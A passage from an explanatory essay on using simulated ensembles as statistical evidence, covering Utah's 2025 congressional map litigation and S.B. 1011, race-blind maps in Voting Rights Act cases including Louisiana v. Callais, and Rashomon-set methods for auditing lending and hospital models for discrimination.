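The court had evidence of intent beyond the simulations. Trende drew Map C by hand in Dave's Redistricting App, an online program, starting from the 2021 plan. The program showed each precinct's past votes as he selected it, and he did not use the option to hide them. He denied considering the data and said that results from 2012 to 2020 would have been worthless to him anyway. Gibson did not believe the results were worthless, although she accepted that he had apparently not chosen the program to see them. Scott Sandall, who co-chaired the legislature's redistricting committee, had criticised a rival map in 2021 because its author used the same program.

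Trende also gave the legislature a hand-drawn map that divided Salt Lake County into northern and southern parts, which would have kept the county's northern Democrats together. He submitted at least ten maps in all, and the committee's chairs published five, leaving that one out. This is probably the most revealing fact about the process, because the chairs were choosing among maps they had in hand. But legislators can prefer one map to another for many reasons, and we can't determine theirs from a single rejected map.

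Some of the other evidence is more ambiguous. The legislature had relied on Trende's ensembles to assure itself that Map C was not partisan, and Gibson counted the bias in those ensembles as evidence of intent. But legislators could also have relied on biased ensembles because they simply trusted a faulty report. Gibson cited a footnote in a 1979 US Supreme Court case, *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, to argue that a law's inevitable effects support a strong inference that lawmakers wanted them. In the same footnote, the Court warned that an inference is "a working tool, not a synonym for proof".

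These facts raise the starting odds of partisan intent in Bayes' rule, and most of them don't depend on anyone's ensemble. If the starting odds were even, an outlier that occurred in 5% of neutral plans would be enough to raise them to 10 to 1, assuming again that partisan mapmakers would produce it half the time.

### An ensemble test written into law

On the day it passed Map C, the legislature also rewrote Proposition 4's test for gerrymandering. The Utah Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), better known as S.B. 1011, made ensemble analysis a legal requirement for congressional plans:

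1. Draw at least 4,000 plans by sequential Monte Carlo.
2. Rank the districts in each plan from worst to best for one party, and average that party's vote share at each rank.
3. Measure how far each plan lies from those averages by squaring its differences from them, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The law calls the result the ranked marginal deviation.
4. Fail the proposed plan if its deviation is greater than that of 95% of the ensemble.

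This test is designed so that about one in 20 neutrally drawn plans fails. The deviation also doesn't show which party a plan helps, so a plan can fail for helping either one. Still, the test is a reasonable way to detect unusual plans, and Map C's deviation was greater than that of 99.99% of Chen's plans.

But S.B. 1011 added a second comparison, which used only the sampled plans that passed a "partisan bias" test. This test shifts the vote by the same amount in every district until the statewide result is tied. With an even number of seats, a plan passes only if each party then wins half of them. Two invented plans for a state with four districts and 34% Democratic voters show how this works when one party is far behind. To reach a tie, the test adds 16 points to the Democratic share in every district.

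| Plan | Democratic share by district | Democratic seats | Shares in a tied election | Democratic seats in a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats kept together | 57, 27, 26, 26 | 1 | 73, 43, 42, 42 | 1 | Fails |
| Democrats divided | 43, 40, 27, 26 | 0 | 59, 56, 43, 42 | 2 | Passes |

The first plan gives Democrats a seat at their usual level of support, but it fails the test as biased against them. The second plan gives them no seats and passes. Political scientists call this the Utah paradox. The bill's third measure, the mean-median difference, has the same problem. The first plan's average is 7.5 points above its median, over the legal limit of two, while the second plan's average is half a point above its median.

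Removing the plans that failed the partisan bias test therefore removed most plans with a Democratic seat. Only 11 of Chen's 10,000 plans would have passed, and six of those had four Republican districts. The share of plans with four Republican districts would have risen from 40% to 84% in Trende's Base set, and from about half to 93.5% in Barber's. The neutral criteria are supposed to exclude the motive being tested, but this step selected plans by their partisan results. Barber testified that he had never before filtered an ensemble by a partisan measure.

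The bill also limited courts to these three tests when reviewing a congressional plan for partisan favouritism. If a plan passed the ensemble analysis, a challenger would need "clear and convincing" evidence of partisan purpose, a higher standard of proof than Proposition 4 had set.

The Utah Legislature's *Legislative Defendants' Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* presents the bill as a good-faith effort to define vague terms. Proposition 4 requires the "best available" statistical methods, "including measures of partisan symmetry", without naming any. Gibson had written in her August ruling that the legislature kept some discretion to choose them. Jonathan Katz, a political scientist at the California Institute of Technology, testified for the legislature that partisan bias is the only valid measure of symmetry. By the legislature's tests, the challengers' maps were the gerrymanders.

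A good statistical reason to fix a test by law is that it prevents experts from trying many scores and reporting the most convenient one. That reason applies only if lawmakers choose the test before they see the map. Here they enacted the test and the map on the same day, and Trende had already checked that every map he submitted passed the partisan bias test.

Gibson blocked S.B. 1011 with a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues. Under a 2024 decision of the state's highest court, the legislature may impair a government reform that voters passed by initiative only if it has a compelling reason and acts as narrowly as possible. She concluded that the bill probably failed this standard because it protected the partisan favouritism that Proposition 4 had banned. The inventors of the partisan bias test had recommended it only for competitive states. Katz agreed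 that he would not judge a plan by one or two rigid cut-offs, and he offered no opinion on Utah. The legislature had not applied the test to the maps for its own two chambers, and those maps would have failed it.

### The appeals and the 2026 election

No appellate court had ruled on the ensemble evidence by early December 2026. On February 20, the Utah Supreme Court dismissed the legislature's appeal against the August ruling (Campaign Legal Center, *Utah Supreme Court Order Dismissing Legislature's Appeal*, 2026). In April it refused permission for a further appeal without giving reasons (Utah Supreme Court, 2026). A federal court also left the new map in place for the midterms after two of Utah's Republican members of Congress and several local officials sued.

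Republican leaders still dispute that a judge may impose any map. Senate President Stuart Adams said that "neither the Utah Constitution nor the U.S. Constitution" allows it, in KSL's *Utah Supreme Court declines Legislature's request to block new congressional map*. An attempt to repeal Proposition 4 by another initiative failed. According to KSL's *Utah Supreme Court justice who signed Proposition 4 repeal petition will stay*, the current dispute concerns a new law that would let three-judge panels take over some constitutional cases. The justices heard arguments about it in October and had not ruled by December 4.

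In November 2026, Democrats won one of the four seats under the court's map. They would probably have done better under Map C. Schott (2026), in *Utah Republicans' least favorite judge may have saved them a House seat*, applied each precinct's votes to the rejected maps and found that Democrats would have led by about 17 points in two of Map C's districts. They would also have narrowly won two seats under the 2021 plan. No district in that plan had a margin above three points, so the parties' statewide totals must also have been within three points of each other.

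A statewide election was very nearly tied a year after Gibson wrote that a tied one "simply does not occur in Utah". The seats followed the pattern the partisan bias test had predicted, with one Democratic seat under the court's map and two under Map C. Trende had argued at the hearing that statewide results understate how well Democrats do in Utah's congressional races, and this election gives his argument some support. The comparison is rough, because different districts would have attracted different candidates.

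The result does little to weaken the case that the legislature intended to favour Republicans, since lawmakers in 2025 had only earlier votes to consult. Barber had tested Map C on 13 statewide contests, and Democrats carried no district in any of them. But the court had described all four of Map C's districts as safely Republican, and at least two were not.

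## Separating race from party

In Utah, Chen was testing for a partisan motive, so his simulated plans ignored party. In a federal lawsuit about race, however, a state has been able since *Rucho* to say openly that it drew its districts for partisan gain. Challengers must then rule out that explanation, which is hard where race predicts the vote. In her dissent from the Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), Justice Kagan cites evidence that as few as 12% of white voters in Louisiana supported the candidates Black voters preferred in statewide elections. A mapmaker there who moves Black voters out of a district to weaken Democrats will draw much the same line as one who moves them because they are Black.

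Kagan illustrates the problem with an imaginary state of six districts. One is a circular county in the middle that is 90% Black, and the five around it are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and gives one to each of six new districts. If the slices are equal, every new district is about 23% Black, and Republicans win all six seats. The map would be the same whether the legislature wanted a sixth Republican seat or wanted to stop Black voters from electing their preferred candidates.

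Minority voters can bring two kinds of claim against such a map. A vote-dilution claim, under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, alleges that the lines give them less opportunity than other voters to elect the candidates they prefer. A racial-gerrymandering claim, under the Fourteenth Amendment, alleges that the state sorted voters by race, whether or not this diluted anyone's vote. In 1982 Congress amended Section 2 to cover practices that result in unequal opportunity. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), challengers had to show that a minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district, that it voted cohesively, and that a white majority voting as a bloc usually defeated its candidates. The court then weighed the wider circumstances, including the state's history of discrimination.

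To decide whether votes have been diluted, a court needs some idea of what undiluted votes would achieve. Courts usually compared a minority's share of the seats with its share of the population, although Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act expressly denies any right to proportional representation.

### Race-blind ensembles

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, suggested another baseline in a 2008 case about the ten city council wards of Aurora, Illinois. Latino residents made up 16% of the city's voting-age citizens and controlled one ward. Easterbrook proposed having a computer draw 1,000 maps without racial data. If 90% of them resembled the city's map, with one safe Latino ward, the city had not diluted anyone's vote. If at least half had three wards that Latinos could control, a court might conclude that it had.

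In *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights* (2021), Chen and Nicholas Stephanopoulos, a law professor at Harvard, applied the idea to the lower legislative chambers of 19 states. For each state, they drew 1,000 plans that ignored race and did at least as well as the enacted plan on population equality, compactness and keeping counties and cities whole. They counted each plan's "opportunity districts", where the candidate minority voters prefer wins and gets more votes from minority voters than from white voters. Most enacted plans had more opportunity districts than the median race-blind plan. Alabama's had 27 for Black voters, four above the median, while Florida's had seven for Hispanic voters, three below it.

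Chen and Stephanopoulos explain why conservative judges might endorse the race-blind baseline, though they do not endorse it themselves. It avoids any promise of proportional representation, and it gives states no reason to sort voters by race or to draw oddly shaped districts that connect distant minority neighbourhoods. It also brings Section 2 closer to a ban on intentional discrimination, since they suggest that it is hard to see why else a plan would have fewer opportunity districts than most race-blind plans. In a state where race and party are closely linked, however, the shortfall could also arise because the legislature was trying to defeat Democrats.

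They also drew a second set of 1,000 plans per state, which ignored party but matched the enacted plan's number of opportunity districts. Comparing the two sets shows that dropping the racial requirement would gain Republicans seats in the Deep South and change little elsewhere. Many scholars had expected it to help Democrats, on the theory that opportunity districts pack Democratic voters. This comparison is easier to interpret than one involving a legislature's plan, because the researchers wrote the rules for both sets and nobody has to guess at a motive.

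### Counting opportunity districts in Texas

Duchin and Spencer (2021), in *Models, Race, and the Law*, replied that the count of opportunity districts was too unstable to support these findings. Ballots are secret, so nobody knows how many Hispanic Texans voted for Barack Obama in 2012, the only election the study used. Analysts estimate this number by ecological inference, which compares the racial makeup of precincts with their vote totals. The method involves random draws, and when Duchin and Spencer reran the original code on the original data, the number of Hispanic opportunity districts in the Texas House plan fell from 28 to 27 on one run and 26 on another.

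Changing the settings made a much larger difference. They varied four choices:

- whether to estimate voting behaviour for each county separately or for the whole state at once
- whether to count all adults or only adult citizens
- whether to estimate turnout and candidate choice in two stages or in one
- how to repair the data for precincts that recorded more votes than they had adults

Depending on the combination, the same 150 districts contained from 34 to 51 opportunity districts. Chen and Stephanopoulos had reported 46. The count varies mainly because of the second half of their definition, which classifies a district by whether minority Obama voters outnumber white ones. When the estimates for the two groups are close, a small error changes the classification.

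The original study assumed that any quirk in the estimates would affect the enacted and simulated plans alike and so cancel out. Duchin and Spencer tested this on two million Texas plans and found that the count for the enacted plan could shift without a matching shift in the ensemble. The full range of 34 to 51 probably exaggerates how far careful experts would disagree, since it includes a combination of settings that they themselves label unstable. With settings like the original ones, they counted 44 or 45 districts. But the settings they consider soundest gave the highest count, 51, which matched the number of districts where minority-preferred candidates had actually been winning. That gap of six or seven districts is larger than the four-seat difference the original study reported for Alabama.

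They also object to treating the median as a target. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times lands heads exactly 500 times in only about 2.5% of trials, so 504 heads is no sign of bias. Similarly, a plan one district below the median is not evidence of discrimination. This criticism applies more to the 2021 study's labels "overrepresented" and "underrepresented" than to ensembles in general, which can be used to report a normal range instead.

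Their most important objection, which would remain even if everyone could count perfectly, is that a minority scattered among a majority rarely forms a majority in a randomly drawn district. They generated two million race-blind plans for each set of districts they studied, 114 million in all. None of the plans had a share of majority-Black districts as large as the Black share of the state's population. Only six of the two million plans for Louisiana's six congressional districts had even one majority-Black district. By that standard, Louisiana's legislature could break up every majority-Black district and its plan would be ordinary, while a plan that kept a single such district would be an extreme outlier. The baseline also takes housing patterns as given, including those that past discrimination produced.

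### Ensembles built around minority opportunity

An analyst studying partisan gerrymandering has a different reason to consider race. If the law requires some districts in which minority voters can elect their preferred candidates, plans without such districts are unlawful and don't belong in the reference set. In earlier cases, experts handled this requirement crudely. For Wisconsin, Chen left seven districts in and around Milwaukee unchanged. For North Carolina, Mattingly kept only plans with one district at least 44.48% Black and another at least 36.20% Black, figures he took from the challenged plan.

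Becker, Duchin and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Redistricting and the Voting Rights Act*, built the requirement into the sampler. Their method has four steps:

1. Use ecological inference to identify the candidate whom each minority group preferred in past statewide elections, with a measure of confidence.
2. Link each general election to the primary, and any runoff, that came before it. A district counts as a success for the group only if its preferred candidate did well enough there at every stage.
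3. Combine the results into a score for how likely the district is to nominate and elect the group's candidates. The method needs at least five general elections.
4. Run recombination and reject plans with too few effective districts. The required number comes from a benchmark, such as an enacted plan that has survived challenges under the Voting Rights Act.

Becker and colleagues avoid racial quotas such as "at least 50% Black", partly because the Supreme Court had struck down districts drawn to meet them and partly because population is a poor guide to election results. One district in Austin, for example, elected a Black representative, Sheryl Cole, with substantial white support. Chen and Stephanopoulos's definition excluded such districts. Becker and colleagues also rely less on ecological inference, since actual vote totals decide whether a candidate carried a district.

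An ensemble of this kind can show whether a plan favours a party by more than the protection of minority voters would explain. It cannot show whether the plan gives those voters too little opportunity, because every plan in the ensemble must meet the benchmark, which may itself be too low. In Texas, the enacted congressional plan had 11 to 13 effective districts out of 36. When the researchers used their algorithm to search for more, they found compact, connected plans with at least 16. A race-blind ensemble does not show how many effective districts a mapmaker could create, because its plans are drawn without trying to create them.

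### From *Milligan* to *Abbott*

The Supreme Court first considered race-blind ensembles as a legal standard in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023). Alabama argued that a plan should violate Section 2 only if it had fewer majority-minority districts than the median or average in a set of millions of race-blind maps. The Court rejected this benchmark. It held that Section 2 concerns discriminatory effects, so a state could not defend a plan by showing that a race-blind process could have produced it. The Court also quoted the federal government's warning that only a small group of university researchers could run such simulations. The decision upheld Section 2, but the election-law scholar Tokaji (2025) notes that it left room for a later challenge to the law's unlimited duration.

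A year later, the Court considered a racial-gerrymandering claim in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP*. It faulted the challengers' simulations for leaving out the legislature's partisan aims. The Court reasoned that algorithms can easily control for party, and that a comparison that ignores party can't rule out partisanship, the most likely innocent explanation. Challengers lose if either politics or race could explain a district's shape. The Court added that anyone with a strong case would have every incentive to produce an alternative map that met the state's political goals with greater racial balance.

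In *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025), a Texas case, the Court went further and said that judges should draw a "dispositive or near-dispositive" inference against challengers in a racial-gerrymandering case who offer no such map. *Milligan* had not imposed this burden on vote-dilution claims, and Alabama had not defended its plan as a partisan one, but that changed with the Louisiana case.

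### The state's own algorithm

About a third of Louisiana's residents are Black. After the 2020 census, the legislature passed a congressional plan with one majority-Black district out of six, and a federal judge found that it probably violated Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The legislature then drew a second majority-Black district, stretching about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. It chose that route to protect Republican incumbents, including the House Speaker, Mike Johnson. Another group of voters sued, calling the new district a racial gerrymander. On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed, 6–3. The majority held that Section 2 did not require a second majority-Black district, so the state had no sufficient reason to draw one by race.

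Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, defined equal opportunity by imagining a computer program that a state might use to draw its districts. The program's settings would include the number of districts, the permitted range of populations, and any lawful priorities the legislature chose, such as keeping counties whole, protecting incumbents or helping a party. A voter's opportunity is whatever chance those settings give them of electing their preferred candidate. Under Section 2, minority voters are entitled to that chance, "nothing less and nothing more".

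The state chooses the criteria for this reference set, including partisan advantage. Kagan argues that it follows the same logic as the benchmark the Court rejected three years earlier. Alito answers that *Milligan* decided only whether Alabama's proposed standard was required, and that the case did not raise the problem of separating race from politics.

Alito also describes evidence that would satisfy the new test. If the state's algorithm yields numerous maps with majority-minority districts, but the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason and eliminates every such district, the inference of a racial motive would be strong. A court could then find a violation without deciding what the legislators were thinking.

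The example resembles outlier analysis but omits the share of maps that have a majority-minority district. If 500 of 10,000 maps had one, many people would call them numerous, yet a legislature that picked a map at random would get no such district 95% of the time. If 9,500 maps had one, a map without one would be hard to explain by chance. Alito gives no threshold and doesn't say whether the share matters.

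In practice, challengers are more likely to rely on an illustrative map, a single alternative that shows what the state could have done. Such a map must now meet two conditions. Its author may not use race as a criterion, because a district that can be drawn only by using race doesn't show whether the state acted lawfully in not drawing it. The map must also do as well as the state's own map on all the state's legitimate goals, including a target number of seats for a party or a margin of victory for a particular incumbent. The illustrative maps from the earlier Louisiana lawsuit failed because they would have put Representative Julia Letlow, a Republican, in a district with over twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans.

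The two conditions are hard to meet together. At the rate Duchin and Spencer found, a race-blind program would draw about 333,000 Louisiana plans for each one with a majority-Black district, even before adding the state's political goals. An expert might run such a program and then pick out the rare plans that qualify, but picking them out requires racial data, and Kagan complains that the majority never explains what it means to "use" race. The Texas plans that Becker and colleagues found would presumably not qualify, because their algorithm deliberately searched for minority opportunity.

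The majority changed the other *Gingles* requirements to match. Challengers must now show that voters divide by race in a way that party does not explain, and evidence about present-day intentional discrimination counts for much more than a state's history.

### The majority's reasons and the dissent

Alito bases his textual argument on the phrase "less opportunity than other members of the electorate". Any voter's chance of electing a preferred candidate depends on who else is in the district, and therefore on the criteria used to draw the map. A Republican in a Democratic district, for example, has little chance. In his view, a minority voter whose preferred candidate loses because of criteria that apply to everybody has no less opportunity than others.

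He argues that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids only intentional discrimination and that Congress may enforce that ban but not enlarge it. On his reading, Section 2 can therefore impose liability only where circumstances support a strong inference of intent. He also points to changes since 1986. Black and white voters now take part in elections at similar rates, and the states where most of these cases arise have two competitive parties whose support often correlates with race. *Rucho* barred federal courts from hearing partisan gerrymandering claims, which gives Democrats a reason to present them as racial ones. He adds that computers now make it easy to find an alternative map if one exists.

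Kagan replies that Congress rewrote Section 2 in 1982 to reverse a decision that had required proof of intent. Legislators knew that states could nearly always supply a race-neutral reason, and they knew from testimony that race and party were increasingly correlated. She cites earlier cases in which the Court let Congress ban practices with discriminatory effects in order to prevent intentional discrimination that would be hard to prove.

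Before *Callais*, a picture of her old circular district was enough to meet the first *Gingles* requirement. Under the new test, if the state says it wanted six safe Republican seats, challengers must draw a map with six safe Republican seats and a majority-Black district. No such map exists, since Black residents there vote Democratic. Controlling for party has a similar effect on the evidence about voters, because little racial difference remains if nearly all Black voters choose one party and nearly all white voters the other.

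The majority suggests that Section 2 still protects minorities where racial groups disagree within one party, as they did in the Democratic primaries in *Gingles*. Kagan doubts that this will help much, because a state could defend the same lines as protecting an incumbent or preserving an existing district. Alito says the Court now requires only circumstances that strongly suggest intent, not proof of it. It is hard to see what those circumstances could be in a state like the one Kagan describes.

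If Section 2 concerns effects, as Kagan believes, the state's partisan aims are not a defence, and the alternatives need not match them. If it concerns intent, challengers must account for party in some way, but the method the Court chose has statistical problems.

### What matching on party removes

Suppose a state's rules allow exactly 1,000 plans for six districts, and each plan is equally likely to be chosen when mapmakers ignore race and party. In this state, unlike in Louisiana, Black voters live close enough together that most of the plans contain a majority-Black district.

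| Republican seats | Plans with a majority-Black district | Plans without one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 948 | 10 | 958 |
| Six | 2 | 40 | 42 |

In the two plans at the bottom left, the district is barely majority-Black and votes Republican because its white residents turn out at a higher rate than its Black residents. Now the legislature enacts one of the 40 plans with six Republican seats and no majority-Black district.

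An expert who leaves party out compares the enacted plan with all 1,000 alternatives. Only 50 of them, or 5%, lack a majority-Black district. The average alternative has 0.95 such districts and the enacted plan has none, so the measured racial effect is a loss of 0.95 districts. An expert who requires every alternative to match the enacted plan's partisan result has only 42 left, and 40 of those lack a majority-Black district, so the enacted plan looks ordinary. The average falls to 0.05 districts, which means matching removes about 95% of the measured effect.

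Neither comparison identifies the motive. To see why, imagine three legislatures that each pick at random from the plans that suit them:

| Aim | Plans it chooses from | Chance of picking one of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither race nor party | All 1,000 | 4% |
| Six Republican seats | 42 | 95% |
| No majority-Black district | 50 | 80% |

Seeing one of the 40 plans multiplies the odds of a racial motive over a neutral one by 20. But it multiplies the odds of a racial motive over a partisan one by 0.84, which leaves them almost unchanged. An expert who ignores party and concludes that the plan is a racial gerrymander has therefore ruled out a neutral motive but not a partisan one. Matching on party can instead hide a racial motive, because it would make the plan look ordinary even if the legislature had cared only about race. An ordinary result is therefore almost no evidence either way.

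Matching works much better when the partisan aim leaves the mapmaker some choice about race. Suppose another legislature in the same state wanted to keep five Republican seats and enacted one of the ten plans in the top row without a majority-Black district. Compared with all 1,000 plans, its plan scores 5%, the same as the first legislature's. Compared with the 958 that also elect five Republicans, it scores about 1%. A legislature interested only in five seats would pick one of those ten plans about 1% of the time, while one determined to avoid a majority-Black district would do so 20% of the time, so the odds of a racial motive over a partisan one rise about 19-fold. Controlling for party, as the Court insists, makes the evidence stronger here, and an expert who left party out would have missed the difference between the two legislatures.

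Requiring a single alternative map discards this information about frequency. Challengers to the first plan could present one of the two maps at the bottom left, which matches the plan's six Republican seats and has a majority-Black district. But 40 of the 42 maps with six Republican seats lack such a district, so the other two are weak evidence that race drove the choice. Those two maps also would not help Black voters elect the candidates they prefer. If neither map existed, the challengers would have nothing to present, and that would be equally weak evidence that race played no part.

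The state can also narrow the set of comparison maps by describing its goals more precisely. If it says it wanted six Republican seats, each with a margin of at least eight points, the two awkward maps probably no longer qualify. If it adds a target for each incumbent, perhaps only the enacted plan remains. A similar problem arises when a bank or an employer defines the purpose that a less discriminatory model must serve equally well. Goals a legislature recorded before drawing its map therefore deserve more weight than goals its lawyers describe afterwards, although the majority in *Callais* does not draw this distinction.

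A more informative test would look for choices that party cannot explain. Suppose a mapmaker needs to remove 10,000 Democratic voters from a district and could take them from either of two neighbouring areas, one mostly Black and one mostly white, that vote the same way. A mapmaker interested only in party would have no reason to prefer either. An ensemble can extend this test to a whole state by holding each district's partisan share within a narrow range and comparing the racial makeup of the districts. The range should come from the election data that the mapmakers used, since two areas that match in one election may differ in another. The test will seldom detect a racial motive, even if there was one, where few white voters are Democrats and few Black voters are Republicans, as in much of Louisiana.

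## Building a comparison set for a predictive model

In the earlier lending example, a bank's model approved 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. To judge this 15-point gap, an auditor needs to compare the model with other suitable models. Each part of the redistricting method has an inexact counterpart in such an audit.

| Redistricting | Lending | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
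| Plan, which puts every precinct in a district | Model, which approves or refuses every applicant | A state has a fixed list of precincts, but a model must also decide about future applicants |
| Districting rules | Accuracy and business requirements | Public law sets most districting rules, while a firm largely sets its own requirements |
| Sampler with a stated target distribution | Training procedure with random steps | Nobody can write down the probability of each model |
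| Political geography | Differences in income, debt and other recorded facts | A firm chooses which facts to record |
| Seats won by a party | Disparity, such as the gap in approval rates | Seats change in whole numbers, while the gap can change by a fraction of a point |
| Enacted plan | Deployed model | Plans are public, but outsiders rarely have the data and code to retrain a model |

The gap can take many values, which helps the auditor, since the tests on North Carolina plans almost never detected bias in scores that take only a few. The audit is harder without a formula for how probable each model should be. Herschlag and colleagues had one for Ohio plans, but an auditor of a neural network can only train it repeatedly and see which models result.

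### Models that are about equally good

The counterpart of the set of lawful plans is the Rashomon set, which contains every model that performs about as well as the best one, or as some other chosen model. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a murder disagree. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, give a definition equivalent to this one:

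R(δ) = {f in H : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + δ}

Here H is the class of models, for example all logistic regressions that use a given list of facts about the applicant. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of such facts into a probability. L(f) is the loss of model f, which measures its errors on a fixed dataset. The baseline model is f₀, and δ (delta) is the tolerance. Suppose the loss is the error rate, the baseline misclassifies 20% of applicants and δ is one percentage point. The set then contains every model in H that misclassifies at most 21% of applicants.

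Each of these symbols stands for a choice that can change the audit's result. A firm that insists it can't lose even a hundredth of a point of accuracy may leave the auditor with almost no alternatives. The dataset matters too. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) gives the example of a model that looks up the most similar past case and so makes no errors on the cases it was built from. The auditor therefore needs held-out data, meaning cases not used to train any of the models. Otherwise the comparison set would include models that fail on new applicants.

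### Retraining the model

The most direct way to sample the Rashomon set is to run the firm's own training program again. Training usually involves random choices, which may include a neural network's starting values, the order in which the program reads the data, and the part of the data it sets aside for testing. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a new seed usually gives a slightly different model.

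The differences can be large enough to matter for fairness. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes six training runs of a speech model that differed only in their seeds. For Black speakers, the group the model served worst, the spread between runs was 2.7 times as wide as the margin of error calculated from a single run. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a study of image classifiers, changing the seed affected the gaps between groups more than changing the training settings did. Very large gaps may be uncommon, though. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes 100,100 logistic regressions trained on samples of COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Some had large disparities in one direction or the other, but small disparities were more common.

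*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which retraining gives independent samples. The developer fixes the procedure in advance, runs it as often as needed and discards any model that fails the accuracy requirement. No run depends on the one before it, so the rank formula for p-values applies and the auditor doesn't have to worry about mixing. Hays and colleagues note that using their method with a redistricting chain would require accounting for the dependence between its samples.

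The drawback is that the sample depends on the procedure. A program might toss a fair coin to decide whether to train a neural network or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. A biased coin that picked one of them nine times out of ten would produce a different ensemble from the same Rashomon set. For some models, changing the seed makes essentially no difference. The standard training methods for logistic regression all arrive at essentially the same formula on fixed data, so 999 new seeds would reproduce the deployed model 999 times and p would be 1. The auditor would then have to vary the data or the settings too, and someone would have to decide how much.

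### Sampling a simple class of models

If the models are simple enough, a computer can list the Rashomon set or sample it evenly without training anything. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, do this for short lists of if-then rules that predict "yes" for anyone who satisfies at least one rule. The loss is the error rate plus a small penalty for each rule. One of their algorithms divides the possible rule sets into random cells, picks a cell and lists the acceptable rule sets in it. They prove that every member of the Rashomon set has nearly the same chance of being drawn. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for sampling the district maps of a real state.

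On the COMPAS data, Ciaperoni and colleagues found pairs of rule sets with similar accuracy and very different gaps between racial groups. But the accuracies in their example range from 56% to 65%, and few firms would treat models that differ this much as interchangeable. The comparison is also hard to interpret if the deployed model isn't a rule set. A neural network, for example, might have a larger gap than nearly all the rule sets only because it is a different type of model.

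### Sampling the decisions themselves

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about *N* people, which avoids having to choose a training procedure or a model class. There are 2^*N* such lists. If an applicant will repay with probability *p*, approval is right with probability *p* and refusal with probability 1 − *p*. The most accurate model therefore approves everyone with *p* above 50%. Reversing its decision about one applicant lowers expected accuracy by |2*p* − 1| ÷ *N*. The Rashomon set contains every list whose reversals together lower expected accuracy by no more than the tolerance.

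For example, suppose four applicants have repayment probabilities of 90%, 60%, 55% and 30%. The first and third belong to group X and the other two to group Y. The most accurate model approves the first three. With a tolerance of eight percentage points, four of the 16 possible lists are acceptable:

| Change from the most accurate model | Expected accuracy lost (points) | Approved in group X | Approved in group Y | Gap (points) |
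|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Refuse the second applicant | 5 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Refuse the third applicant | 2.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Refuse both | 7.5 | 50% | 0% | 50 |

For a real dataset, Dai and colleagues sample the acceptable lists with equal probability. Their program starts from the most accurate model and goes through the applicants one at a time. If either decision about an applicant would stay within the tolerance, given the current decisions about everyone else, the program chooses between them with a fair coin toss. If only one would, it keeps the more accurate decision.

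This is a Markov chain, so mixing is again a concern. The chain can at least reach every acceptable list, because it can always return to its starting point by undoing reversals, which never exceeds the tolerance. The program discards the first 500 passes through the data and keeps every tenth pass after that, which gives 950 models from 10,000 passes. Dai and colleagues derived a formula for the average gap across the whole set when the dataset is large, and their samples agreed closely with it.

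### German Credit, Adult and Health

They tried the method on three datasets common in fairness research. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real people, so they estimated them with logistic regressions. Estimates from a different kind of model gave much the same results. For comparison, they also trained logistic regressions with varying settings and kept those that met the tolerance.

| | German Credit | Adult | Health |
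|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 1,000 | 46,443 | 184,308 |
| Disadvantaged group | Women | Women | People over 60 |
| Accuracy a model must give up to remove the gap in positive predictions | Under 0.5 points | Just over 2 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Decisions reversed in an average sampled model (tolerance of 2 points) | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Share of the tolerance used by an average logistic regression | About 40% | About 15% | About 2% |

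The last row shows a weakness of sampling all lists with equal probability. The less accurate models are so numerous that they dominate the sample, as winding districts do in redistricting. Dai and colleagues proved that for a large dataset and a small tolerance, the average model in the set is almost as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. Trained models are more accurate than this average.

Equal-probability sampling is a poor standard for judging a deployed model. In a large dataset, the reversals are almost independent of one another, so their effects on the gap should largely average out, leaving the sampled models with nearly the same gap. An ordinary logistic regression could then look like an extreme outlier only because training doesn't make its changes at random. In the Health data, picking among logistic regressions could reduce the gap further than picking among sampled lists,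 which fits this explanation.

Models with no gap exist even at small tolerances, but random sampling is very unlikely to find them. With a tolerance of two points on German Credit, the fairest of 40 sampled models would have a gap about 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. A deployed model can therefore look ordinary among the sampled models even though the firm could have built a much fairer one. Samples of race-blind maps have the same limitation.

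Two models with similar accuracy can also differ in whose decisions they change. With a tolerance of 0.4 points on German Credit, the average sampled model reversed 6.2% of the decisions about women and 5.1% of those about men. The model that removed the gap reversed 11.6% for women and 3.3% for men. An auditor who measures only the gap would miss this difference.

### When there are too few places

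If a firm or hospital has a fixed number of places, accuracy over all applicants matters less than how many of the people it selects are qualified. Jain and colleagues studied this case with artificial patient records modelled on a real hospital's. In one version, the hospital could enrol 250 of 1,000 patients in a care programme. About 320 were qualified, meaning they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the following year. The hospital enrolled the 250 patients with the highest predicted probability of being qualified.

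The researchers sampled the Rashomon set in four ways. They measured discrimination by dividing the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. The table gives averages over 250 simulations.

| How the models were varied | Models within the tolerance | Different selections of patients | Lowest ratio found |
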